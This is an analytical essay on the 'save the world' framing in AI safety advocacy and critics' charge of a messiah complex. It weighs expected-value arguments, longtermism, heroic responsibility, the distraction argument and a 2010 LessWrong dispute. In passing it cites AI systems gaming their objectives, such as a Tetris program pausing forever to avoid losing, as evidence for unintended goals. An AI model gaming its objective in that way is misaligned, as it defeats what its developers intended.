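# "Save the world" framing and the charge of a messiah complex in AI safety advocacy

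## What the framing is and what its critics charge

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some people in the field work on everyday failures of AI products. Others fear that a system far more capable than people could escape human control and end humanity, and they often describe their work as saving the world. Critics have called this a messiah complex, an everyday term for believing that one is specially placed or chosen to save others. From 2010 to 2012, the dispute was mainly about what the Singularity Institute, a small organisation with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as its researcher, claimed about itself.

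The technical name for the danger is existential risk. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect (one person, a locality, or the whole world) and by whether the victims can recover (endurable) or not (terminal). A stolen car, for example, is a personal, endurable risk, while a genocide is a local, terminal one. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning it would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom classed even a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from it. His 2002 list of things that might kill everyone already included a badly programmed superintelligence, such as a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator to solve it.

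"Global catastrophic risk" is a looser term for worldwide disasters, whether or not humanity would survive them. The scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* notes that the term has no single precise definition. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), a research centre at Oxford, conceded that "existential risk" is jargon and that "extinction risk" is sometimes the better phrase because everyone understands it.

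Much of the early worry about AI extinction came out of two overlapping movements, the rationalist community and effective altruism. The rationalist community grew around Yudkowsky's writings and LessWrong, the web forum he founded in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better. Effective altruism uses "scientific evidence and careful reasoning" to decide how to do good, according to its introductory page, *Find the best ways to help others*. Longtermism came out of effective altruism. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) cites the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, who defines longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time".

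The psychologists Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, in *The Longtermism Beliefs Scale*, break longtermism into three principles. People should keep future generations in mind, they have a duty to protect them, and what they do now can make a difference. By their account effective altruism asks for equal regard across social distance, so that a stranger abroad counts as much as a neighbour, and longtermism extends this across time. It is easy to see how someone who accepts all that, and who also thinks AI might kill everyone, ends up working on AI. (How far the sheer size of the stakes should settle the matter is a separate argument.)

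The paper *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that these circles have merged into a single community, sustained in part by web forums and career advice. That fairly describes the core, but not everyone who fears AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak about its dangers, came to similar fears after a long career in mainstream computer science.

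### What counts as "save the world" framing

The framing presents AI safety work as what stands between humanity and extinction, and the people who do that work as responsible for the outcome. A warning about AI can do neither. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the post announcing researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The accusation is very alarming, but it puts the responsibility on the companies and gives Coxon no special role in saving humanity.

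Nate Soares, now president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (called the Singularity Institute until 2013), decided to save the world before becoming concerned about AI. *On saving the world* (Soares 2014) describes a teenage resolution to fix the world by redesigning government: "I didn't believe I was going to save the world. I just decided to." Years later, Soares read Yudkowsky's essays and concluded that AI was the more pressing problem.

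The most demanding version is called heroic responsibility. LessWrong's reference page *Heroic Responsibility* defines it as the responsibility to get the job done no matter what, without shifting any of it on to others. The phrase comes from Yudkowsky's novel retelling the Harry Potter story. In it, Harry tells Hermione that reporting a bullying case to a teacher does not end her responsibility, because "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". The line is a character's, and readers have argued for years over how literally to take it. Some clearly do apply the idea to AI. *Path to victory*, a March 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides people into those who are willing and able to take heroic responsibility and those who are not, though it suggests that very few could take it for the whole problem.

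Some uses of the phrase "saving the world" don't reflect this framing. *How to Save the World*, another LessWrong post, uses it to mean doing the most good possible, a goal that a malaria charity could also claim. Counting search hits for the phrase on the forums would therefore overstate how common the framing is.

### What "messiah complex" can mean

"Messiah complex" is not a diagnosis in the DSM, the main American manual of mental disorders. In arguments about AI, writers use the term to make at least three different claims and easily slip from one to another.

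Sometimes critics claim that a particular person has an inflated view of their own importance. In a similar vein, O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes technology "prophets" who believe that only they can keep humanity safe from what they are building. To prove this about a particular person, a critic would need to know what that person privately thinks, and public statements are a poor guide. Either side could cite Soares's two sentences, since they combine an enormous aim with almost no expectation of success. Similarly, someone who says that their work matters a lot because hardly anybody is working on the problem might be vain, or might just be reporting how few people work on it.

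A different claim is that the cause itself resembles a salvation story. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, lists six steps that recur in religious prophecies of the end: a spoiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when survival is in doubt, a rescue by some higher power, and utopia. In the AI version, Thelot casts the AI researcher as the rescuer, the one individual who can solve the alignment problem (getting an AI system to share human values). The philosopher Émile Torres goes further and calls a group of Silicon Valley beliefs, including longtermism and effective altruism, a "secular religion". Seth Lazar, another philosopher, told Religion News Service that this account is highly polemical and leaves out much of the history of AI. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan replies in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving this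 world, and that there is nothing sinister in doing it together.

I think most readers would grant that the resemblance Thelot describes is real, but Thelot also concludes from it that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties. This does not follow, because a story about a real danger can have the same six steps. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and Thelot's own example of a rescue in a secular story is a team of scientists who work out at the last second how to divert one.

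The remaining claim is about how a group behaves. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, charges the rationalist community with producing salvation stories and abusive experiments, and asks what that history means now that its alumni want the public to trust them on AI. The investor Marc Andreessen made a cruder version of the charge in April 2026 with the phrase "apocalypse cult". Such a claim needs evidence about who gave orders, who could leave, and what happened to people who disagreed. Whether a group mistreats its members is a separate question from whether anyone feels chosen, since either can be true without the other.

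None of these claims establishes whether AI could end humanity, since someone with an absurdly high opinion of themselves may still be right about a danger. How listeners react is also a separate question from whether the warning is true, because they can be put off by a true warning or persuaded by a false one.

### The four charges

Under the name-calling there are claims about cause and effect, which researchers can in principle check.

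One charge is that the framing draws people and money away from nearer causes. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* accuses effective altruism of winning supporters with global poverty and then moving them on to AI, and notes that Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, made AI safety a priority area in 2016. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of extinction pulls attention from harms that AI does now, such as its use in war. Techdirt's complaint concerns donors and careers inside one movement, while Lennard's concerns public attention. Lennard blames chief executives, many of whom safety advocates blame too. Both complaints depend on what would have happened otherwise. For example, a programmer who goes into AI safety instead of joining an advertising firm takes nothing from malaria nets.

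Critics also say that the framing affects who joins the field. A call to save the world may appeal much more to some temperaments than others, and so draw in people who were already unusual. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes students at the University of Pennsylvania who are "determined to rescue humanity" from AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces the problem to the field's founding idea, that a small group of very smart people could save the world without anyone's help or permission. People who do not think of themselves as very smart will presumably not join a field that presents itself this way.

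The charge that the framing harms some of its believers comes largely from inside the movement. *Freaking out about x-risk doesn’t help*, a post by someone who works on AI danger, calls it "delusional and not helpful" to do that work believing one can fix the problem alone. Elmore, in *Coming out of the trance of overresponsibility*, describes the relief of remembering that the threat of superintelligence is not her fault. A commenter on *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, who admits to often thinking in terms of heroic responsibility, argues that it has a bad record and leads people to take on more than they can manage. Harm may also reach people outside the movement. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that apocalyptic talk about AI, credible or not, can push a few listeners towards violence.

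Finally, the framing may make the warning less credible to the public and to other researchers. People who think they are hearing a prophet may stop listening to the argument. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a further obstacle with researchers: those who worried about extinction built their own intellectual world outside the universities, and so gave up some of academia's strengths along with its baggage. Prospect makes the opposite complaint about credibility, that interviewers credulously accept every prediction of doom from an AI insider. Both criticisms could be true, but only of different audiences, and a study of the general public would not tell us what machine-learning professors think.

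### What each kind of evidence can show

Reasoning can show what must be true for a charge to hold. The distraction argument, for instance, holds only if attention is scarce and the two topics compete for it. It would fail if worry about extinction made people more worried about AI in general. Only measurement can show which of these happens and how large the effect is.

The written record is good for establishing dates and wording. Old posts preserve what advocates said before anyone had a reason to revise it, and grant records show that money moved from one cause to another, but not why. Quotations can also mislead, because a critic who reads ten thousand forum posts will find a few grandiose ones whatever the rest are like.

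Experiments are the best way to test the charge about the warning's credibility. A researcher randomly gives half of a sample a plain warning about AI and the other half the same warning with a passage about the few people who can save the world. If the sample is large enough, a difference in trust between the halves is very likely due to the passage. But this only measures what strangers think a few minutes after reading a paragraph. Testing the charges about selection and harm would require randomly assigning people to spend five years in a movement, which no experiment can do.

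Surveys reach more people and cover more topics, but they rely on what people say about themselves. Syropoulos and colleagues ran six studies with 4,878 participants to build a seven-item measure of longtermist belief, and compared the scores with, among other things, people's intentions to donate, volunteer and change career. People may not act on those intentions, and a correlation does not show whether the belief produced the intention, the intention produced the belief, or a generous temperament produced both. One of the items states that there are things "we" can do to steer the future, and a person can agree with that without believing that they are the one to do it.

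Researchers who do fieldwork spend months among the people concerned and can observe things a questionnaire misses, such as whether colleagues admire someone who never takes a day off, or what happens at dinner when a newcomer doubts the premise. But fieldwork covers only a few places at one time, usually ones that agreed to have a visitor, and it cannot show how common such behavior is.

Case reports of breakdown or violence show that these things can happen and in what order events occurred. They don't give a rate, because the reporter rarely knows how many people were exposed to the same ideas and came to no harm. Ten breakdowns would be alarming in a network of 500 people, but in a network of 20,000 that might be a lower rate than among graduate students. Even a high rate would not establish the cause, because the movement could either attract anxious people or make people anxious. Distinguishing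 between these explanations would require measuring the same people before they joined and again some years later, including those who had left.

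## Arguments for and against putting world-scale causes first

The case for putting extinction prevention first rests mostly on expected value, which multiplies how good an outcome would be by the probability of bringing it about. A lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of $100 has an expected value of $10. By the same rule, a tiny chance of saving everyone can be worth more than the certainty of saving a village.

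Suppose a project cuts the risk of human extinction by one in a million. About 8 billion people are alive, so it saves 8,000 of them in expectation. *Our Top Charities* (2025), from the American charity evaluator GiveWell, puts the cost of saving a life at $3,500 to $5,500, depending on the programme, with malaria nets at $5,500. Saving 8,000 people with nets would therefore cost $44 million. A donor who cares only about people alive today should back the project if it costs less than that, and buy nets if it costs more.

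Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, also counts the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, 10^16 more people could live. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 10 billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. Bostrom uses a cut a hundred times smaller, one millionth of one percentage point, which would still save 100 million lives in expectation. The estimate is meant to be conservative, since it leaves out space colonisation and minds running on computers.

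If computer emulations of human minds are included, Bostrom reaches 10^52 future lives. He gives that figure a 1% chance of being right and calculates that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would gain 10^20 expected lives. A reader could not reproduce this result and set out the steps in *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. On those figures the answer should be 10^30, so the printed total is too small by a factor of ten billion. Correcting the error changes nobody's conclusion, which ought to make people a little nervous about how much it depends on the numbers.

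In an earlier paper Bostrom concluded that anyone who simply adds up welfare should make existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes this line and disagrees with it, although it argues from longtermist premises. It rejects a rule of thumb Bostrom calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any future without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object in *Against Maxipok* that futures without a catastrophe can still differ enormously in value. In an example from Forethought's newsletter, a world government would lower extinction risk from 1% to zero but lock in authoritarian rule and make all later civilisation 5% worse. If the freer future is worth 100, keeping the status quo is worth 99 in expectation and the world government is worth 95, yet maxipok favours the world government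 because it removes the extinction risk. So people can accept the huge numbers without agreeing that saving the world comes before everything else.

### How much of this needs longtermism

The case for putting world-scale causes first depends less on counting future generations than critics often assume. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make the case for the United States without counting them. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine published estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics, 5% for nuclear war) into a total risk of 17%. This implies roughly a 1% chance that an American alive today will die in such a catastrophe in the coming decade, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

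They then estimate that a package of precautions would cost under $400 billion over ten years. Most of the money would go toward preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion toward AI safety and governance. If the package cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $7 million or more when it assesses safety rules, so the benefit would be at least $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for a decade. About 80% of that benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test even without counting the benefits to people not yet born.

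The argument's weak point is its estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds like this one and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They find that plausible, and they may be right. For pandemics they can also cite history, since something as bad as COVID-19 happens about once a century, but there is no such record for AI.

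Longtermism is needed, however, for the stronger conclusion that preventing extinction outranks every other cause, whatever the sacrifice. Shulman and Thornley think no democracy could follow that conclusion, because a government that tried would have to raise taxes and cut Social Security, medical care, parks and sport for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would soon remove it.

The stronger conclusion also depends on an assumption about extinction risk in every later century. In the blog series *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad sets out to identify ways in which estimates like Bostrom's get inflated, and assumptions about later risk are a plausible source. Call the chance of extinction in any one century r. If r never changes, a humanity that survives this century can expect (1 − r)/r more centuries. At r = 20%, that is four centuries, or 4 billion lives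 at Bostrom's billion per century. A one-in-a-million cut in today's risk then saves 4,000 future people on average, compared with ten billion in the original calculation. For humanity to last a billion years on average, r would have to be about one in ten million.

People who think the present is extremely dangerous therefore also have to think the danger is temporary, because otherwise the enormous number no longer follows. Many AI safety advocates believe that humanity has to get through one transition and will be much safer afterward. They could be right, but this is an extra premise, and a fairly hopeful one.

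| Who decides, and whom they count | Lives saved by a one-in-a-million cut | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A donor counting people alive now | 8,000 | $44 million |
| The US government counting Americans alive now | 330 | $2.3 billion |
| A donor who adds future people, with a 20% risk in every later century | 12,000 | $66 million |
| A donor who adds 10^16 future people | about 10 billion | $55 trillion |

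The government's figure is so much higher than the first donor's because the two put different prices on saving a life. The donor uses what it costs the next-best charity to save one ($5,500), while the government uses what Americans will pay to avoid a risk of death ($7 million). A project can easily be worth funding for the government but not for a donor who would otherwise have bought malaria nets.

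Every row of the table assumes that a project lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, a figure nobody can measure. It combines a guess about how likely extinction is with a guess about how much a given project changes that. A project might even raise the risk, since research meant to make AI safer could also make it more useful and speed up its development. Suppose a project has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is then a tenth of the figure in the table, and the first donor should pay no more than $4.4 million.

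The problem gets worse when the calculation includes 10^16 lives, because a project can then match saving 8,000 lives by cutting the risk by less than one in a trillion. No one could distinguish an effect that small from no effect, or from slight harm, using any evidence. If the calculation counts only living people, a project must have a larger effect for the same money, so people can at least argue about whether it does.

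### From large stakes to a personal duty

Expected value can show that a problem deserves work without settling who should do it. People usually argue for a personal duty by saying that the outcome matters more than anything else, hardly anyone is working on the problem, and the institutions that should handle it are failing, so whoever has noticed must see that it gets solved. This reasoning leads to heroic responsibility. In the passage from Yudkowsky's novel that LessWrong quotes, Harry accepts only success as meeting the duty. Following the school rules doesn't count, nor does somebody else being in charge, and "even trying your best isn't an excuse".

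The arithmetic doesn't support that last step. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, and one person's whole career reduces it by one part in a million. That leaves 99,999 of the original 100,000 parts in a million. By the sums above, it is still a wonderful career, worth 8,000 lives. But if the world does end, it almost certainly won't be because this person took weekends off. The post *Freaking out about x-risk doesn’t help* draws the same conclusion from experience. It says that averting the danger will take many people doing a small part each, that they might not all do it, and that if the worst happens "it won't be our fault".

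Defenders read heroic responsibility more gently, as a question people ask themselves rather than a standard for blaming anyone. An engineer who reports a cracked beam has done the job as written, but one who also checks a week later whether anyone fixed it has done better, and most workplaces could use more of that. Defenders add that most people err by attempting too little, dropping ambitious projects because failure would be embarrassing.

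This argument is persuasive for an engineer checking beams. It also fits the bullied schoolgirl in the novel, because a determined person can stop the bullying. But nobody can prevent extinction alone, so anyone who applies the engineer's useful habit of checking to that goal will find every day that they have fallen short.

Another objection is that someone who accepts no excuse for failure will start to see rules as obstacles. In the comments on *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, one participant argues that ordinary good deeds tend to turn out well, while clever schemes in which the end justifies fraud or violence are "usually actually bad". Some defenders of heroic responsibility agree, and say it obliges people to make very sure they are right before they defy their assigned duties. But a person who feels answerable for the survival of the species is under great pressure,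 which makes it harder to check their own reasoning.

### The case for nearer causes

The best-known critics in this debate wrote about effective altruism as a whole, and their arguments often apply as much to distributing malaria nets as to AI safety work.

Special obligations are duties that people owe to someone in particular, such as a child, a neighbour or a fellow citizen. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can rescue either his wife or a stranger. Williams thought that if the man has to check whether morality permits him to prefer his wife, he has had one thought too many. Alice Crary draws on Williams in *Against "Effective Altruism"* (2021). Crary argues that effective altruists try to judge the world from no particular standpoint, but that some of what matters morally can be seen only by people inside a relationship or a struggle.

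A defender can grant that special obligations come first and point out that they rarely fill a whole life. A parent can look after a child and still choose between two jobs. Special obligations can also support world-scale causes, because extinction would kill the child too. Anyone who accepts Shulman and Thornley's figure of 1% per decade therefore has a reason to worry about catastrophe for their own child's sake. Crary would probably say that this misses the point, since the objection is to the weighing itself, not to something left out of it. Still, a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between applicants, even if it declines to compare them openly.

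In *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (2024), Leif Wenar argues that donors on another continent seldom know what their money does after it arrives, and that the headline figure for lives saved leaves out harm that aid can do. Bed net charities have a good answer, because randomised trials compared child deaths from all causes in areas with and without nets, so the estimate already accounts for any deadly side effects within the trial areas. The trials would not detect slower damage, such as a health ministry coming to depend on foreigners. Wenar was writing mainly about aid, but his objection is stronger against AI safety, which has no answer of this kind because nobody can run a trial comparing the world with and without that work.

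Wenar also objects that the people who make these decisions aren't accountable to those affected by them. AI safety work is meant to benefit everyone, including people not yet born, and nobody has consulted them. Shulman and Thornley offer the most practical reply, which is that longtermists should promise to press in politics only for measures that pass a cost-benefit test. Such a test relies on what present citizens will pay for their own safety, so it ties policy to the wishes of people who can vote. But the promise would not bind a private foundation or an AI company.

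Amia Srinivasan's *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), a review of a book by MacAskill, makes a political objection. It argues that effective altruists take the world as given and ask what one more individual can add to it, while saying little about how power works or what people could change by acting together. Srinivasan illustrates the problem by asking for the expected value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary, which is hard to estimate. Nathan Robinson's *Defective Altruism* (2022) argues more bluntly that socialism is the more effective kind of altruism and that longtermism gives comfortable people a reason to overlook those who are suffering now.

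Expected value reasoning does not rule out collective action. A political movement is a gamble with a large payoff and an unknown probability, and so is AI safety. But this reply also supports part of Srinivasan's criticism, because people who are willing to guess the odds of extinction by AI can hardly ignore land reform or trade unions on the ground that the odds are too hard to guess. In AI, at least, the charge of ignoring politics is weaker than it was, since the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause in development and campaigners later got a bill on catastrophic risk as far as the governor of California. Robinson's objection is weakened by Shulman and Thornley's calculation, which counts only the living. Concern for people who suffer now therefore cannot by itself rule out spending on AI, and a critic has to argue that the risk is small or that the spending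 would not reduce it.

### The argument from failed prophecies

Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, imagines a stranger who announces that God is coming, perhaps in 200 years and perhaps in 20. If humanity has prepared, there will be heaven on earth, and if it hasn't, everyone will die or worse. Briggs writes that most arguments for large investments in AI alignment have the same form. People have made many such claims and so far all of them have been wrong, so Briggs gives this one a weight very close to zero. Surveys of believers don't help much, because earlier prophets had learned followers too.

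Briggs's opponents answered with other precedents, in which a warning would have sounded far-fetched but been right. A physicist in 1942 might have warned of a bomb that could destroy cities, and a doctor in January 2020 might have warned that a new disease would kill millions. An Aztec scout in 1519 might have reported strangers landing on the coast, and a sensible listener who knew how often the priests had been wrong would have ignored the report. Briggs replied that AI warnings should be compared only with claims that a godlike being will soon arrive and bring either paradise or ruin, not with all predictions of huge change. Critics of that reply noted that a messiah's intentions are usually well known, whereas the worry about AI is that nobody knows what its goals would be.

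This argument could go on for a long time, because each side can choose a reference class that supports its answer. The record of past extinction predictions was also bound to contain only failures, since nobody would have survived to record a correct one. Those failures do show that people who named dates based on scripture had a bad method, but they show much less about a different method.

A long run of failures also doesn't make the probability as low as Briggs wants. A standard estimate for the chance of something that has never happened in n trials is 1/(n + 2). After a hundred failed prophecies, that gives about 1%, and 1% of 8 billion people is 80 million. The estimate treats all prophecies as alike, which is doubtful, but so does the original argument. Briggs can fairly reply that the same calculation would have required people to drop everything for each of the hundred prophets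 in turn, which makes it a bad rule to follow.

Predictions of disaster from AI can be judged by the reasons behind them. Climate scientists also predict disaster, and they have earned belief by making forecasts that others could check. A review of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000 found that all 17 correctly projected warming and 10 came close on the amount. Forecasts of AI progress have a patchier record. Japan put $850 million into its Fifth Generation computer project from 1981 and had little to show for it when the project ended in 1992. More recently, forecasters have tended to underestimate progress, which Shulman and Thornley note has exceeded almost all expectations.

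Parts of the argument for AI risk can be checked in the same way. Shulman and Thornley describe a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and another trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level. When researchers moved the coin, the program kept heading right. These cases support the claim that AI systems can acquire goals their makers did not intend. They fall far short of showing that such a system would kill everyone, but they are more evidence than prophets have offered for their claims.

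### What a bad motive proves

Explaining why an author would like an argument to be true does not answer the argument. Someone who wants to be a savior can still be right about a danger, just as someone who sells flood insurance can be right about a flood.

Motive matters when listeners have to take a speaker's word. They can check an argument for themselves, but when a speaker only says "I put the risk at 10%", it is fair to ask how the speaker came to say it. The useful test is whether this person would have given the same warning if there were no danger.

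Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. A careful speaker would warn of it 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not, so that speaker's warning should raise the listener's estimate to 50%. A speaker who longs to be a saviour might warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it were not, so the same warning should raise the estimate only to about 11%. The second speaker's warning is very weak evidence for the danger, but it is not evidence against it. Even if the speaker were certain to give the warning whether or not the danger were real, the estimate would stay at 10%, and the listener would have to look for other evidence.

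A speaker's motives can also make a warning more credible. Geoffrey Hinton gave up a post at Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, which makes his warning harder to attribute to self-interest. The same test applies to people who play down the danger. Nick Clegg dismissed speculative and futuristic predictions about AI while he was president of global affairs at Meta, which was spending heavily on AI, though his position there doesn't make him wrong.

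### The distraction argument, premise by premise

The distraction argument says that talk of extinction diverts other people's attention, which could hold even if every advocate were modest and sincere. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument from newspaper pieces and interviews in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so readers have some reason to check the steps in their reconstruction.

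In one version of the distraction argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI systems that don't exist yet. A further premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

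Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment in AI rose as fear of it spread, but they doubt that the fear caused the rise. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, and they argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the fear. They also point out that extra investment could pay for work on present harms. This seems right, though a simpler explanation doesn't rule out that fear contributed to the investment.

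They make a similar point about executives, who were prominent in policy debates long before anyone discussed extinction by AI. Tobacco and energy executives shaped policy by playing down the dangers of their products. AI executives did sign the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, but so did many academics and others with no commercial interest in AI.

Their evidence on whether companies steer the public conversation is weaker. It consists of Google's apology for an image generator that produced biased pictures and a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators. Neither fact rules out the critics' account, because a company can silence its employees about today's problems while its chief executive gives interviews about the distant future.

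People who argue that attention to catastrophic risk doesn't distract politicians from current problems cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. His decisions show that the catastrophic-risk bill did not stop the others from becoming law. But the argument is about time, and even a vetoed bill takes up the time of the legislators who wrote and passed it.

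The remaining premise is that these effects would amount to distraction. Swoboda and colleagues deny that attention is a fixed quantity, since worry about one danger from AI may lead people to ask about others. They concede some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias and toxicity from training data may help with present harms but do nothing to prevent extinction, and a regulator can't require everything at once. They conclude that the claim of distraction is "largely unsupported", which is weaker than saying it is false.

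The counts behind that verdict date from late 2023, some months after the risk of extinction from AI became front-page news. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. At Britain's AI Safety Summit, by contrast, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle present harms.

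Google search data suggest that interest in extinction risk slightly raises interest in some topics and slightly lowers it in others. In a statistical model of searches since January 2022, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in extinction risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. For 10 of the 14 topics, the estimate was too close to zero to tell the direction of the effect. The model is weak evidence for either side because it assumes that general interest in AI is the only thing that drives both kinds of search, which is surely false.

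Grants to groups that work on present harms seem to have grown. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would put more than $200 million into work on present harms, but they gave no timetable.

This evidence makes it hard to believe, at least for 2023, that talk of extinction wiped out interest in bias or deprived the organisations that fight it of funding. It may still have reduced their funding, because nobody knows how much they would have received if the public had never heard of extinction risk. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so money awarded in August 2023 may reflect decisions from before the spring. Policy has also changed since then, with President Trump revoking Biden's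 order in January 2025.

The two sides also mean different things by attention. Search data and the experiment that Hoes and Gilardi later ran concern what members of the public think about. Many critics care more about what institutions attend to, such as the topics on a summit's agenda, the people a new government institute hires and the experts a committee calls. Because a committee has limited time for hearings, one topic can displace another there far more easily than in the public's mind. Similarly, a fund that serves both causes has to divide its budget, though a foundation that never considered extinction risk loses no money when others take it up. Testing the milder charge would require agendas, staff lists and budgets from institutions that took up extinction risk, from before and after they did so, and the same records from similar institutions that did not.

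## The 2010 to 2012 dispute over the Singularity Institute's claims about itself

*Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) is the earliest detailed argument on record that talk of saving the world can backfire. A mathematics graduate student posted it on LessWrong that August under the name multifoliaterose. The post takes for granted that governments and universities neglect the danger of human extinction and that more people should think about it, but argues that the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky above all, were driving people away from the issue.

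It quotes Yudkowsky saying on video what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, would take over "responsibility for seeing the planet through to safety". Another colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, would have the task of recognising a second Yudkowsky, if one showed up who could take over the project. Yudkowsky said he knew of nobody else at the time who could.

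Multifoliaterose thought many listeners would take this as a claim that Yudkowsky's work was worth more to humanity than the work of virtually everyone else alive. Airedale, a donor and former visiting fellow of the institute, understood Yudkowsky to mean that few people are both able to do this research and willing to spend their lives on it. That is a much smaller claim, and it was probably true in 2010, when hardly anyone worked on the problem.

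### How dislike of a speaker could reach the cause

The argument starts with someone saying, or seeming to say, that their own work matters more than almost anyone else's. Even if that is true, listeners can't check it, so they don't believe it.

The listener then wonders why anyone would say such a thing, and an obvious answer is that the speaker wants status. People resent someone who seeks more status than they think he has earned. The post also borrows an idea from the LessWrong writer Yvain, that some people hold odd beliefs to feel important privately. A man who thinks he has seen through the official story of 9/11 loses standing with nearly everyone he knows, but he can think of himself as one of the few who understand. A listener who has met such people may put the AI researcher in the same group.

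After that, the dislike spreads from the speaker to the subject. Yvain had compared the brain to a forum where readers vote things up and down, so someone with a cat allergy votes "cats" down a few points. A listener who votes Yudkowsky down will also vote down whatever he stands for, including the effort to prevent extinction. Finally, people who never heard the remark notice that others find the subject cranky, and avoid it to protect their own reputations.

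If all of this happens, the listener ends up less willing to think about extinction than someone who has never heard of Yudkowsky. The post concludes that Yudkowsky had increased existential risk by making such claims, and that donations to the institute probably did harm on balance. It advises donors to withhold money until the institute required its staff to be more careful. It also reports that Carl Shulman, who later worked with Thornley on the cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes, disagreed. Shulman thought the institute had done some damage of this kind but more good.

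multifoliaterose's evidence for all this was that most of the clever people they had met in graduate school who knew of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible. In the comments, a reader who claimed to be very open to contrarian views said the post, if anything, understated the problem. A newcomer wrote that much of the material set off their "kook bells".

Testimony like this shows that the institute put off some educated people who might have been sympathetic. It can't show how many, because a graduate student's friends are not a sample of any wider population, or what the net effect was, because the same comment threads include people whom Yudkowsky's writing had won over. Nobody had asked the mathematicians what they thought about extinction before they came across Yudkowsky, so the claim that they had become less interested was a guess.

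The testimony also mixes several possible causes. Some people who recoiled from Yudkowsky might have recoiled from anyone who told them in 2010 that a computer might kill everyone. The reader who thought the post was an understatement said the worst example was a quarrel that summer, in which Yudkowsky deleted a post by a user called Roko, who then left the site. That quarrel had little to do with claims of personal importance. To separate these causes, someone would have had to compare people who learned about the danger from Yudkowsky with people who learned about it from another source, such as Bostrom.

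Vanity may also have mattered less than the post supposes. One commenter pointed out that if future people outweigh everything else, as they do in Bostrom's reasoning, then any work against extinction is more valuable than nearly all other work. Even a modest person who accepts that reasoning has to conclude this about their own job. Outsiders who reject it see someone choosing a standard that ranks their own work very highly, and the commenter likened their annoyance to the anger that vegetarians provoke. If so, a more tactful spokesman would have helped somewhat, but the cause itself would still have irritated people.

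### The charge of "delusions of grandeur"

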